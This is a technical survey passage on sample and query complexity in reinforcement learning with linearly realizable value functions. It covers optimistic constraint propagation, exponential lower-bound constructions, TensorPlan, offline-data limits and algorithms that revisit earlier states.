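Noise is not a serious obstacle in a problem with a single step. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* shows that the number of times the learner's uncertainty about its chosen action exceeds ε is at most the eluder dimension multiplied by (4β/ε² + 1), where β depends on the amount of noise and the level of confidence. The learner can therefore handle noise by repeating each independent observation about 4β/ε² times. In a problem with several steps, however, the learner does not observe noisy labels of Q* that it could average.

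Earlier work had a similar limit. Lihong Li and Michael Littman reduced reinforcement learning to KWIK ("knows what it knows") regression, in which a method must either predict a value accurately or report that it cannot. This regression is easy when the data are exact and linear, and Wen and Van Roy note that the reduction then also gives the bound of dH episodes. The reduction allows random transitions, but Li and Littman did not show how to solve the general regression problem efficiently, and Wen and Van Roy thought it unclear whether anyone could.

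### A matching lower bound

No algorithm can improve on OCP's bound for every problem. For any learner, eluder dimension K and horizon, Wen and Van Roy construct problems on which that learner fails in at least K episodes.

The construction has K pairs of states, and each of the first K episodes starts in a different pair. The first action determines which state of the pair the learner occupies for the rest of the episode. One choice earns R̄ at every step, including the first, and the other earns −R̄. A separate unknown number for each pair determines which choice earns R̄, so Q* is a weighted sum of K basis functions, and experience with one pair does not help with another. Whichever action the learner picks on its first visit to a pair, that action is wrong in some problem consistent with everything the learner has seen.

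In this argument, an adversary sets the rewards after seeing the learner's choice. If the rewards are fixed beforehand and the learner chooses by coin toss, the learner will guess about half the pairs correctly. The construction then guarantees only K/2 failures on average, which is still linear in K.

The theorem also bounds the regret, the total shortfall from the optimum over all episodes. If every reward is at most R̄ in absolute value, a failed episode loses at most 2R̄H. The regret is then at most 2R̄H times the eluder dimension, however long the learner runs. The construction above reaches this bound exactly. With separate weights at each step, the bound is 2R̄dH².

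### Quadratic costs, sparse weights and computing time

In some problems the form of Q* is known beforehand. In a classical case from control theory, with n state variables and m action variables, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic. Q* at each step is then a quadratic function of the n + m variables, so at most (m + n + 1)(m + n)H/2 episodes are suboptimal. With four state variables, one action variable and 100 steps, the bound is 1,500 episodes, even though the number of states is infinite.

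The bound can also be much smaller than dH if only a few basis functions matter. If at most k of the d weights at each step are nonzero, even if the learner does not know which, two candidates differ in at most 2k weights per step and the bound falls to 2kH. With 50 steps and 1,000 basis functions, of which 5 matter at each step, it falls from 50,000 episodes to 500. The smaller bound requires that the values of any 2k basis functions at any 2k state-action pairs form an invertible matrix, which fails if two pairs have identical basis function values.

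The computing time depends on how hard it is to find the highest candidate value. With linear basis functions every constraint is a linear inequality in the weights, so this is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. OCP solves one such program per action to choose its move, one per action to find U, and one more to find L. For a class with p weights in total, Wen and Van Roy bound the work per step by order

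(|A| + |C|) |C| p^4.5 B

operations, where |A| is the number of actions, |C| the number of stored constraints and B the number of bits per value. If OCP keeps only the constraints that settle a new independent value, |C| stays below a fixed limit and the guarantee still holds.

This worst-case bound can be very large. With 1,000 weights, p^4.5 alone is about 3 × 10¹³. The bound also grows with the number of actions, so it does not directly apply to the quadratic case, where the actions are continuous. It does not cover the sparse case either, because linear inequalities cannot describe the set of weight vectors with at most k nonzero entries. For general classes of functions, finding the highest candidate value can be intractable.

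The result also matters for planning with a known model. If a deterministic problem always starts in the same state, at least one of the first D + 1 simulated episodes must be optimal, where D is the eluder dimension. The planner can then repeat the actions of the best episode. With a linear basis and a modest number of actions, this takes polynomial time, which earlier methods did not guarantee.

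### Two experiments

The 2013 conference paper contained no experiments, and a referee asked for some. In the journal version, published in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 2017, Wen and Van Roy compare OCP with least-squares value iteration (LSVI), a standard method that uses regression to fit the values at each step to labels.

One experiment uses the chain with 50 states, 50 steps per episode and 1,500 episodes. Each step has its own weights for between 2 and 20 basis functions. One of these is Q* for that step, another is constant, and the rest are random. With 20 basis functions per step, OCP took about 900 episodes to learn to reach the reward, compared with the theorem's bound of 1,000. The number of failures grew linearly with the number of basis functions. LSVI with ε-greedy or softmax exploration would need a calculated average of 5.6 × 10¹⁴ episodes to reach the reward,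 because its estimates stay at zero until the first success, whatever the basis functions. Its expected number of successes in 1,500 episodes is about 3 × 10⁻¹².

The comparison shows a large advantage over random exploration, which is the weakest baseline in a deterministic system. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Efficient Exploration and Value Function Generalization in Deterministic Systems*, a referee objected that a learner could explore until it knew the whole system and then act optimally. On this chain the objection is fair. There are 98 state-action pairs outside the last state, and a learner that knew the rules were the same at every step could try each pair once in at most 98 episodes. OCP with 20 basis functions per step needed about nine times as many. But mapping a system takes longer as the number of states grows, while OCP's bound depends only on the basis, so the objection is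 weaker when there are too many states to visit.

The other experiment simulates a pendulum balanced upright on a cart. Every tenth of a second, the learner either pushes the cart left or right with a force of 50 newtons or does nothing. An episode ends when the pendulum falls or after an hour, and the reward is the time it stayed up. The basis divides angle and angular velocity into 31 intervals each, which gives 961 groups of states, plus one more for a fallen pendulum. Each of these 962 groups has one basis function for each of the three actions, for a total of 2,886.

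Over 1,000 episodes, LSVI with ε-greedy exploration kept the pendulum up for less than 2 hours in total, an average of under 7.2 seconds per episode, which was clearly better than random actions. Wen and Van Roy report that OCP outperformed the best version of LSVI by orders of magnitude, averaged over 100 simulations. When they added a random disturbance of up to 2.5 newtons to every push, both methods did worse, but OCP still did much better than LSVI.

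The main theorem does not explain this success. Grouping the states only approximates Q*, and the disturbance makes the system nondeterministic. Even with an exact basis, a bound of 2,886 failures would allow all 1,000 episodes to fail. The experiment suggests that OCP can tolerate some randomness when it is small compared with the control, here at most 5 per cent of a full push. It does not show how much of the benefit came from directed exploration and how much from keeping a set of candidates, because the only fitted method in the comparison explored at random.

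## An exponential lower bound with perfect basis functions

OCP's guarantee covers only deterministic systems, so a different method might still do as well when outcomes are random. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that no method can do so in general. The planner in their theorem has every advantage. Q* lies exactly in the span, the planner knows all the states, actions and basis functions, and it has a generative model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Even so, for any planner that always comes within 9/128 (about 0.07) of the optimal total reward, there is a problem on which it needs an average of at least

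min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H))

queries. Here Ω(d) stands for at least some positive constant times d. With discounting, the bound is e^Ω(d).

Even without basis functions, a planner with a generative model can choose actions using a number of queries that does not depend on the number of states. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng showed in 2002 that it can do this by sampling the tree of possible futures from its current state. But with A actions and a horizon of H steps, this takes at least on the order of A^H queries, and no planner can avoid that without further structure. Correct basis functions were supposed to remove this exponential dependence on the horizon.

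### Billions of nearly perpendicular vectors

The construction relies on a fact about geometry in many dimensions. The overlap of two vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It is 1 if the vectors are equal and 0 if they are perpendicular. A space of D dimensions has room for only D mutually perpendicular vectors. But if overlaps between −c and c are allowed, a consequence of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees room for about e^(Dc²/8) vectors.

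With c = 1/5, that is about 22,000 vectors in 2,000 dimensions, 7.2 × 10¹⁰ in 5,000 dimensions and 5 × 10²¹ in 10,000 dimensions.

So many vectors fit because high-dimensional random vectors rarely overlap much. If each vector has 2,000 entries of equal size with random signs, the overlap of two vectors is the average of 2,000 fair coin flips, each counted as +1 or −1. The chance that this average is further than 1/5 from zero is below 10⁻¹⁷. There are about 2.4 × 10⁸ pairs among 22,000 vectors, so most likely no pair exceeds this limit.

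Simon Du and colleagues had already used such vectors to prove a lower bound for problems where Q* is only close to the span of the basis functions. Weisz and his co-authors had to construct problems where Q* lies exactly in the span.

### One hidden action and values that shrink

Each vector belongs to one action, and one action, called the hidden action, is the best choice in every state. Every episode starts in the same state and lasts H steps. The hidden action earns an immediate reward, and the rest of the episode earns nothing. Any other action earns nothing and leads one level deeper into a tree, where each state records the actions taken so far. If an action is repeated, the rest of the episode earns nothing.

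If the agent reaches the last step without having taken the hidden action, a new action other than the hidden one earns a reward of 1 with a tiny probability and 0 otherwise. This is the only randomness in the problem.

Each possible hidden action defines one such problem. The problems share the same states, actions and basis functions, and the planner is not given the hidden action.

The reward for the hidden action shrinks by about half with each step of delay. The table gives values for H = 50, assuming the other actions' vectors are perpendicular to the hidden action's.

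| Step | Value of the hidden action | Value of another new action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.00078 | 0.00039 |
| 50 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

For other overlaps, a wrong first action has a value between 0.13 and 0.27. The hidden action is therefore always better by more than 1/4 at the first step, while the differences at the last step are all around 10⁻¹⁶.

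### How Q* stays in the span

Let n be the number of steps left, including the current one, and let m = 1/(3 × 2^H). In state s, the vector of basis functions for a new action a has one entry equal to 0.6 × 2ⁿ − 0.7. The other entries are the action's vector v_a multiplied by 2ⁿσ(s,a), where σ(s,a) is a scaling factor explained below. All the basis functions are zero for a repeated action, or once the rest of the episode is worthless.

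The correct weights are m for the first entry and m times v* for the others, where v* is the hidden action's vector. This gives

Q*(s,a) = m [0.6 × 2ⁿ − 0.7 + 2ⁿ σ(s,a) ⟨v_a, v*⟩],

where ⟨v_a, v*⟩ is the overlap of the two vectors. The weights depend on the hidden action but the basis functions do not, so knowing the basis does not reveal which action is hidden.

For this formula to give Q*, it must satisfy the Bellman equation. A wrong action earns nothing before the last step, so its value must equal the value of taking the hidden action one step later. The scaling factors achieve this. They equal 1 in the starting state. After action a in state s, the factor for any new action b is

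σ(sa,b) = 0.6 + 2σ(s,a) ⟨v_a, v_b⟩,

where sa is the state that a leads to. To check the Bellman equation, take b to be the hidden action and replace n by n − 1. Its value one step later is

m [0.6 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.7 + 2ⁿ⁻¹ (0.6 + 2σ(s,a) ⟨v_a, v*⟩)],

which simplifies to the formula for Q*(s,a) above.

The same rule applies to every action b, hidden or not, so the scaling factors don't reveal which action is hidden either. Since no overlap between different actions exceeds 1/5 in size, the factors stay between 0.2 and 1. The hidden action has an overlap of 1 with itself, so it remains the best choice in every state that the planner can reach without taking it.

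The first basis function is also necessary. Without it, a wrong action whose vector has a negative overlap with v* would force negative overlaps at the next step too, which according to Weisz and colleagues would reveal a lot about the hidden action.

### What a query reveals when it misses

At the last step, the mean reward of a wrong action is between 0.1m and 0.9m, where m is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for H = 50. Apart from this reward, a query that does not use the hidden action returns the same result in every version of the problem. A planner can therefore learn which action is hidden only by trying that action or by receiving one of these rare rewards.

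The proof compares these problems with a test problem that has the same tree but no hidden action and no rewards. If there are k actions and the planner makes N ≤ k/4 queries, at least one action has at most a 1/4 chance of being tried in the test problem. The proof then makes that action the hidden one. As long as the planner does not try it, each query returns the same result as in the test problem with probability at least 1 − m. If N is also below about 1/(3.5m), the chance (1 − m)^N that no rare reward appears is above 3/4. The planner therefore misses the hidden action with probability above 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16.

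Each wrong first action lowers the value by at least 1/4, so a planner within 9/128 of the optimum can choose one with probability at most 9/32. This is below the error rate above, so the planner must continue beyond the N queries with probability at least 9/32. It therefore makes at least 9N/32 queries on average.

Two simple strategies come close to this bound. The planner can try every action once in the starting state, where the hidden action's reward of 0.533 is obvious. This takes k queries, which gives the term e^Ω(d). The planner can instead repeat queries at the last step until it has seen enough of the rare rewards to estimate the means. This takes at least about 1/m queries, which gives the term 2^H.

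With 5,001 basis functions and 50 steps, k is 7.2 × 10¹⁰, and the proof guarantees that some version of the problem requires at least 5 × 10⁹ queries. With 2,001 basis functions, it guarantees only about 1,550 queries, fewer than the number of basis functions. With these constants, the exponential bound becomes large only with several thousand basis functions. The published corollary allows overlaps up to 1/4, for which the detailed proof gives 1.5^H instead of 2^H. Limiting overlaps to 1/5 gives 2^H and changes only the constant in e^Ω(d).

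In the discounted version, larger basis functions at later steps cancel the effect of discounting. Because the problem has no fixed horizon, the tree can then be as deep as the proof requires. That depth removes the second strategy, and the bound is e^Ω(d) for discount factors of at least 2/3.

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) derives the same kind of bound from a general measure of how much reward a learner must give up to gain information. The expected regret over T episodes is at least of order min(2^H, 2^Ω(d), T), up to logarithmic factors. A learner can therefore keep losing a roughly constant amount per episode until the number of episodes is exponential in the smaller of d and H.

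### How one random reward defeats constraint propagation

Wen and Van Roy's theorem would guarantee at most d suboptimal episodes if the last reward were not random. Suppose each last-step query returned the mean reward, such as 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, instead of a random 0 or 1. Then d queries with linearly independent feature vectors would determine the weights and reveal the hidden action, however small the rewards were, provided the arithmetic was exact. In the example above, 5,001 well-chosen queries would be enough, instead of at least 5 × 10⁹.

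The random reward is almost always 0, so OCP would record the last action's value as exactly 0, although the true value is between 0.1m and 0.9m. This constraint excludes the correct weights. Once OCP has recorded zeros for d linearly independent inputs, only the all-zero weight vector satisfies its constraints, and it estimates every action's value as 0.

Each of these constraints is wrong by less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. But values at the first step are around 2⁵⁰ times larger than at the last, so an error of that size at the last step corresponds to an error of up to about 0.3 at the first. The hidden action's lead is no larger than this first-step error. A planner could avoid the false constraints by averaging repeated samples, but it would need about 1/m queries for each informative reward.

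Only the last reward is random, and its standard deviation is below 2 × 10⁻⁸. The problem is still hard because the mean reward is even smaller. Therefore, no method can extend OCP's guarantee to random rewards for every number of actions.

### Short horizons

The lower bound does not rule out efficient planning when H is small. Weisz and colleagues show that LSVI, the regression method from the OCP experiments, finds a policy within δ of the optimum with about

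H⁵ d^(H+1) / δ²

queries, up to logarithmic factors. (The detailed theorem has 2d in place of d.) For any fixed H, this is polynomial in d and does not depend on the number of states or actions.

Their version of LSVI starts at the last step and works backward. At each step it samples repeatedly from at most 4d log log d + 16 state-action pairs, chosen to carry as much information as possible about the others. With this choice, an error e in the labels causes an error of at most √(2d) × e in any fitted value.

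The labels at earlier steps also contain the errors of the fit one step later, and these errors need not lie in the span. The bound on the total error therefore grows by a factor of about 2 + √(2d) per step, which is 12 for d = 50. If sampling causes an error of 0.001 in the labels, the bound on the error in the fitted values is 0.011 at the last step, 0.143 one step earlier and 1.73 two steps earlier. To keep the final error constant, each additional step requires about 12² = 144 times as many samples, so ten additional steps require about 4 × 10²¹ times as many.

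The lower bound shows that some multiplication of errors along the horizon is unavoidable, so this growth is not only a weakness of LSVI. With a stricter limit on the overlaps, the construction has fewer actions, but the values shrink faster, by a factor that can approach √d/2 per step. A gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

### Fewer actions

Few planners face 7 × 10¹⁰ actions, and one could object that any planner would struggle with so many. *Linear Reinforcement Learning with Ball Structure Action Space* (2022) describes lower bounds of this type as needle-in-a-haystack searches, in which only one of exponentially many actions produces rewards.

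This construction needs a huge number of actions, because a planner with few actions could try each of them once. But a large number of actions is not enough to make learning hard. In one-step problems, realizability is enough for efficient learning however many actions there are. The same is true over many steps if the action values of every policy, not just the optimal one, lie in the span of the basis functions.

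Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, answered the objection with a different construction. They proved that even if the number of actions is only about the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/2), planning can require

2^Ω(min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)))

queries. As before, the planner has a generative model and the transitions are deterministic. The bound also holds if V* is in the span instead of Q*, or if both are in the span at every state the planner can reach.

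This time the secret is a corner of a hypercube, given by p coordinates that are each +1 or −1. The planner starts at the corner where every coordinate is +1, and each of its p actions flips one coordinate. After every p steps, the current corner counts as a guess. Each guess must differ from the previous one in at least a quarter of the coordinates. If a guess differs from the secret corner in fewer than a quarter of them, the episode ends with a chance of a reward. Otherwise the planner makes another guess.

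Each move to a new guess multiplies the best reward still available by at most 25/32, or about 0.78. The optimal policy is worth at least 0.34, while a planner whose first eight guesses miss has an expected reward of at most about 0.11. If every guess misses, the final reward is random, with mean at most (25/32)^(K+1), where K is the number of guesses in an episode. Again, planners learn the secret only by coming close to it or by receiving a very rare reward. At most a fraction e^(−p/8) of the corners are close enough to reveal it.

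Q* is linear in this problem because the value of optimal play is a polynomial of degree four in the coordinates of the secret corner. If each product of up to four coordinates counts as a separate weight, about p⁴ weights are enough. This is why the bound contains d^(1/4).

The drawback is that the bound grows much more slowly with d. For p = 100, the problem needs about 10⁸ basis functions, and the constants in the proof give a lower bound of only about 840 queries. The theorem rules out a polynomial guarantee, but it does not show that planning is hard with a realistic number of basis functions.

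The lower bound also rules out a natural way to handle large action sets, which is to split each choice into yes-or-no decisions. A choice among 7.2 × 10¹⁰ actions would become 37 steps with two actions each. But the partly made choices would become new states, and the planner would need basis functions for them that keep the optimal values in the span. If a planner could always construct a small basis of this kind from what it knows, methods for two actions would efficiently solve the problems used to prove the bound, which would contradict it.

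### TensorPlan

Weisz, Amortila and colleagues (2021) showed in *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* that planning can be query-efficient when V* is in the span and the number of actions A is constant. Their algorithm, TensorPlan, finds a policy within δ of the optimum using a number of queries polynomial in (dH/δ)^A and in a known limit on the length of the weight vector. It works with local access and random transitions.

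Like OCP, TensorPlan keeps a set of possible weights and chooses optimistically among them. Unlike OCP, it can average over random outcomes.

1. From the weight vectors still in the set, choose one that gives the starting state the highest predicted value.
2. Simulate episodes. In each state, estimate the one-step error of every action, which is its expected reward plus the predicted value of the next state minus the predicted value of the current state. Take the action whose error is closest to zero.
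3. If a state has no action with an error close to zero, the weights fail the test. Collect more precise data there, remove all weight vectors that clearly contradict the data, and return to the first step.
4. If all the simulated episodes pass, keep the weights and use them to choose actions.

Suppose there is no noise and the chosen weights pass the test in every state their policy reaches. Each reward then equals the drop in predicted value from one state to the next, so the policy's rewards add up to the predicted value of the starting state. This optimistic prediction is at least V* because the correct weights are always in the set, so the policy is optimal.

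The worn machine shows how the test works, in a discounted version. Suppose the planner knows that a sound machine is worth 10 but does not know the value v of a worn one. The one-step error is 1 − 0.2v for running the worn machine and 6 − 0.8v for repairing it. At least one error is zero when their product is zero:

(1 − 0.2v)(6 − 0.8v) = 6 − 2v + 0.16v² = 0.

The solutions are 5, the value if the owner never repairs the machine, and 7.5, the optimal value. Both pass the test because each is the value of some policy, and an optimistic algorithm then selects 7.5.

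This equation becomes linear if we treat v and v² as separate unknowns. The name TensorPlan comes from this step. With d weights and A actions, the product of the errors is linear in (d + 1)^A products of weights. Each time weights fail the test, the planner gains a linear equation that does not follow from the earlier ones, so without noise there can be at most (d + 1)^A failures. For 50 basis functions, this limit is 2,601 with two actions and 3.5 × 10⁸ with five. With noise, a version of the eluder dimension that allows for small errors replaces this count.

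The published bound is polynomial but very large. For two actions, d = H = 50, a tolerance of 1 and weight vectors of length at most 1, its main term is about 10³³ queries, far more than the roughly 10¹⁵ possible sequences of 50 actions. The bound covers the worst case, and the algorithm may need far fewer queries in practice. Weisz and his co-authors left open whether the algorithm's computing time is also polynomial.

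They also asked whether the exponential dependence on the number of actions is necessary. The number of actions in the hypercube construction is at most polynomial in d, so the construction shows that no planner can be polynomial in d, H and the number of actions together.

A fixed horizon also matters for TensorPlan. Weisz and colleagues describe a deterministic, undiscounted problem without a time limit, in which the planner moves through a grid with coordinates −1, 0 and 1 towards a hidden corner. Every action has the same cost, except that staying at the hidden corner is free. V* depends only on the distance to that corner, which is linear in the current coordinates. But the planner sees the same cost everywhere until it finds the corner, which could be any of 2^d. With a number of actions proportional to d, any planner that comes within 0.5 of the optimum needs on the order of 2^d/d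 queries for some decision.

### Random transitions with few actions

The few-actions paper extends TensorPlan to Q*, but only for deterministic transitions, though rewards may be random. The following summary combines this result with the others for problems with a fixed horizon H and Q* in the span. Here, "polynomial" means polynomial in d and H.

| Transitions | Rewards | Number of actions | Queries needed |
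|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | Any | Polynomial |
| Deterministic | Random | Constant | Polynomial |
| Deterministic | Random | At least min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)) | Exponential in the worst case |
| Random | Random | Constant | Open in 2021 |

The restriction to deterministic transitions is there because Q* contains a maximum over the next action. If an action always leads to the same next state, its value equals the reward plus the value of one of the A next actions. A planner can multiply the A possible errors, as TensorPlan does for V*. If the action can lead to 20 different states, the best next action may be different in each. With two actions per state, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations of best next actions, so the product has about a million factors instead of two. V* avoids this problem because it has only one value per state, so its average over the next states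 is linear in the weights.

This explains why TensorPlan does not carry over directly, but it does not prove that planning is hard in the open case. In their paper on few actions, Weisz and colleagues stated this case as an open question for planners with local access. Karimi and Tan listed the known sample bounds for linear Q* in 2025, and none covers random transitions with a fixed number of actions without a further assumption. Ke and colleagues' March 2026 overview has no such result either, but it also omits the extension of TensorPlan to Q*, so it is incomplete and gives only weak evidence that the question is still open.

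## How access to data changes the answer

The exponential lower bound of Weisz and colleagues holds even with a generative model, and weaker access adds difficulties. A learner with a fixed data set can fail on a problem that an interacting learner solves in one episode, and a learner that must play whole episodes can fail on a problem that is easy with a simulator. Letting the learner return to visited states or ask an expert a few questions removes some of these difficulties.

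### A data set that leaves out the rewards

In offline (or batch) reinforcement learning, the learner receives a set of recorded transitions and cannot collect more. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) gives a small problem that such a learner cannot solve, however much data it receives.

In state A, the learner chooses whether to move to state B or state C, and either move earns 0. State B leads back to itself forever and earns r at each step. State C does the same but earns r′. Both r and r′ are unknown numbers between 0 and 1.

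| State and action | First basis function | Second basis function | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, move to B | γ | 0 | γr/(1 − γ) |
| A, move to C | 0 | γ | γr′/(1 − γ) |
| B | 1 | 0 | r/(1 − γ) |
| C | 0 | 1 | r′/(1 − γ) |

The weights r/(1 − γ) and r′/(1 − γ) reproduce Q* exactly. The only decision comes at the start, so every policy has these same action values.

Suppose the data contain only moves out of A, half of them to B and half to C. For ordinary regression this would be an excellent data set, because labels for Q* at these two inputs would determine both weights. The learner has only the Bellman equation, however. For the move to B, it reads

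γθ₁ = 0 + γθ₁,

which is true for every θ₁. The equation for the move to C is just as empty. At γ = 0.9, either move could be worth anything from 0 to 9, and more copies of the same transitions do not narrow the range. An online learner would visit B and C once each and know both rewards.

### Noise that doubles at every step

With a fixed horizon, exact data would prevent this failure. Zanette (2020) points out in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* that d exact observations at each of the H steps, or dH in total, are enough because the learner can work backwards from the last reward. The problem becomes hard again if that last reward is noisy.

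In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assumed that the action values of every policy lie in the span of the basis functions and that the data cover all directions of the weights as evenly as possible. (Formally, the average of φφᵀ over the data has a smallest eigenvalue of 1/d at each step, the highest possible when no vector of basis functions is longer than 1.) They proved that even under these favorable assumptions, estimating the value of a policy to within a constant error, with probability 0.9, can take on the order of (d/2)^H samples.

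For example, when d = 8, each step of their construction has four ordinary states and one special state. In an ordinary state, the first of the two actions leads to the special state of the next step, and the second leads to the next step's ordinary state with the same number. The special state leads to the next special state under either action.

Each of the eight pairs of an ordinary state and an action has its own basis function, which equals 1 at that pair. In the special state, the four basis functions for the first action each equal 1/2. The four pairs with that action have equal values, so the value of the special state is half their sum, or twice the value of one pair. With d basis functions instead of eight, the factor is √(d/2) instead of two.

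The data contain only ordinary states, where all rewards are 0 until the last step. The last reward is +1 or −1, with a mean of either 0 or 2^(−H). Since the value doubles at each step, the first special state has value 0 in one case and 1 in the other. Telling the two cases apart means distinguishing a fair coin from one with a bias of 2^(−H), which takes about 4^H flips. A problem with H = 20 steps, 100 states and two actions therefore needs about 10¹² samples.

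The special states also give rewards, which the data do not include. When d = 8, the reward in the first special state is either 0 or 1/2, so a learner that starts an episode there can tell the cases apart after one action.

The same construction prevents a learner from finding a good policy if we add an initial choice between a sure reward of 0.5 and entering the problem. The wrong choice yields 0.5 less than the right one, and the learner cannot choose well without knowing whether the problem is worth 0 or 1.

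If the learner evaluates a policy here by least squares, working backwards from the last step, its estimates are correct on average but their variance grows exponentially with H. Wang and colleagues also bound the squared error for data that resemble what the evaluated policy would encounter. Their bound contains a product of factors, one for each step, that measure the mismatch and are at least 1. Over 20 steps, factors of 1.1 multiply to about 7, while factors of 4 multiply to about 10¹².

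### When no data set works

A data set that included all 100 states would prevent this failure, so the choice of data could be to blame. Zanette therefore lets an adviser choose the data. The adviser knows every problem the learner could face, but not which one it actually faces, and must fix the whole list of observations in advance. The learner then receives the exact reward and transition probabilities for everything on the list.

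In these problems, the starting state offers a safe action that earns 1/2 and ends the process. Every other action is a vector with non-negative entries and length at most 1. A secret vector w of length 1 determines the results. Let x be the overlap of the chosen action with w. The action leads to a middle state with probability x/γ, capped at 1, and otherwise ends the process. The middle state offers the same actions except the safe one.

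There are two versions of each problem. In the barren version, only the safe action earns anything. In the rich version, an action also earns x − γ if x is above γ. Repeating the action w then earns 1 − γ at every step, which is worth 1 in total. Any other vector has the value

0 + γ × (x/γ) × 1 = x if x is at most γ, and (x − γ) + γ × 1 = x if x is above γ.

Q* is therefore linear. Its weights are w in the rich version and zero in the barren one, and the safe action has its own basis function.

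The two versions differ only for actions with an overlap above γ. At γ = 0.99, these actions point within about 8 degrees of w. The number of such narrow regions needed to cover all directions grows rapidly with dimension, and Zanette loosely describes the growth as (1/(1 − γ))^d. For vectors with 21 entries and γ = 0.99, the exact expression in the theorem gives about 3 × 10¹¹ observations. With fewer observations, some w remains uncovered, and the learner cannot tell whether the safe 1/2 is the best available or only half of the best.

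An online learner needs 22 observations if it sees exact transition probabilities. It first tries each of the 21 coordinate vectors multiplied by γ, and each time the probability of reaching the middle state equals the corresponding entry of w. It then tries w and sees a reward of either 1 − γ or 0. If it saw only individual transitions, it would need repeated trials to estimate the probabilities. A learner with a fixed data set can also work out w from the transition probabilities, but it cannot then try w to see the reward.

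### Episodes that end too early

Choosing data adaptively is not always enough, even if in every state the value of the best action exceeds that of every non-optimal action by at least a constant Δ, the suboptimality gap. This assumption rules out the hard problems of the previous section, where the differences in value between actions shrank to about 10⁻¹⁶ by the last step.

Simon Du and colleagues showed in 2019 that, with a generative model, realizability of Q* is enough for efficient planning if the best action's value in each state exceeds that of any suboptimal action by at least Δ. The planner starts at the last step and samples well-chosen state-action pairs until its estimates are less than Δ/2 from Q*, which makes its greedy action there optimal. At the step before, it can try any action and then act optimally, so the total reward it collects is an unbiased, though noisy, estimate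 of Q*. Errors therefore no longer multiply as it works backwards.

An online learner cannot always find a near-optimal policy with a manageable number of samples. In *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) construct problems with a suboptimality gap of 1/24. In these problems, finding a policy within 0.05 of the optimum, even with probability 0.1, takes a number of samples exponential in the smaller of the feature dimension d and the horizon H.

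Their construction again gives the actions nearly perpendicular vectors, with overlaps between −1/6 and 1/6, and hides one action k. There is one state for each action, and each episode starts in a random state. For state i and action j, let p be 1/3 plus the overlap of their vectors, so p lies between 1/6 and 1/2. The table describes every step before the last, for a state i other than k.

| Action in state i | Reward | What follows | Q* |
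|---|---|---|---|
| i | 1/8 | Nothing more to earn | 1/8 |
| k (hidden) | p | Nothing more to earn | p |
| Any other action j | −p/3 | State j with probability p, otherwise nothing more to earn | p × overlap of j and k |

The last entry follows from the Bellman equation. The best value in state j is 1/3 plus the overlap of j and k, so action j is worth −p/3 + p × (1/3 + overlap), which is p times the overlap. If the basis functions are p times the vector of j, the correct weights are the vector of k. One more basis function represents the value of action i. The hidden action is worth at least 1/6 and the next best at most 1/8, which gives the gap of 1/24.

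Before the last step, a learner gets information about k only by taking the hidden action. At the last step, every action's reward equals its Q* value, so d suitable observations are enough to determine the vector of k. A planner with a generative model can make these observations directly. An online learner must first reach the last step, but it gets past each earlier step with probability at most 1/2 and cannot go back when it fails. With 50 steps, it reaches the last one in at most about 2 of every 10¹⁵ episodes. Finding the hidden action by chance is no easier, because vectors of 10,000 entries allow about 10¹⁵ actions.

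A modified construction shows that the problem remains hard even when each state has a policy that reaches it with certainty. In this version, the hidden action leads to a state from which the agent can reach all others, but finding these policies requires finding the hidden action.

Wang and colleagues also give conditions under which a gap is sufficient online. One condition requires that, for every policy and at every step, the average squared loss is at most a constant times the square of the average loss. This excludes problems in which a few rarely visited states account for nearly all the loss. In the construction above, the constant would have to be exponentially large. Wang and colleagues left open whether a gap also fails to help when the number of actions is only polynomial.

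### Restarting from a saved state

This problem would be easy if the learner could go back to earlier states. When a move from state i to state j failed, it could return to i and try again, so each move would take at most six attempts on average. The learner would reach the last of 50 steps after about 300 attempts, and could then try up to 10,000 actions there to find the vector of k.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting*, proved that restarts help in every problem where Q* lies in the span of the basis functions and there is a gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. Their learner may return only to states from the current episode. The algorithm estimates each action's value as a fitted value plus a bonus, which is large when the data contain little information about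 that action's combination of basis functions.

1. Play an episode, always taking the action with the highest estimate.
2. Refit the weights, starting with the last step. Move back to an earlier step only if the bonus of the action taken at the following step is small compared with Δ.
3. If the bonus is too large, return to the state where that action was taken, play on from there, and refit again.

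With high probability, each estimate lies between Q* and Q* plus twice the bonus. If twice the bonus is less than Δ, the action with the highest estimate is optimal, because a non-optimal action's true value is at least Δ lower and its estimate exceeds that value by less than Δ. The restarts therefore ensure that the learner refits an earlier step only when the actions it took at later steps were optimal. Those later steps supply valid labels for Q*, as they do for a planner with a generative model. The labels leave out the bonus, which would distort them.

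The average loss per episode falls below ε after about

d²H⁷/ε²

samples, up to constants and logarithmic factors, provided that there are also at least about d²H⁵/Δ² episodes. The number of restarts is at most about d²H⁵/Δ². Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions, although computing time grows in proportion to the number of actions.

The limit on restarts does not depend on ε either, so restarts make up a smaller share of the learner's samples as the target accuracy increases. The numbers are still large. For d = H = 10 and Δ = 0.1, d²H⁵/Δ² is already 10⁹, and the theorem multiplies this by at least 256 and a logarithmic factor. The algorithm also requires the value of Δ in advance.

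### A few questions to an expert

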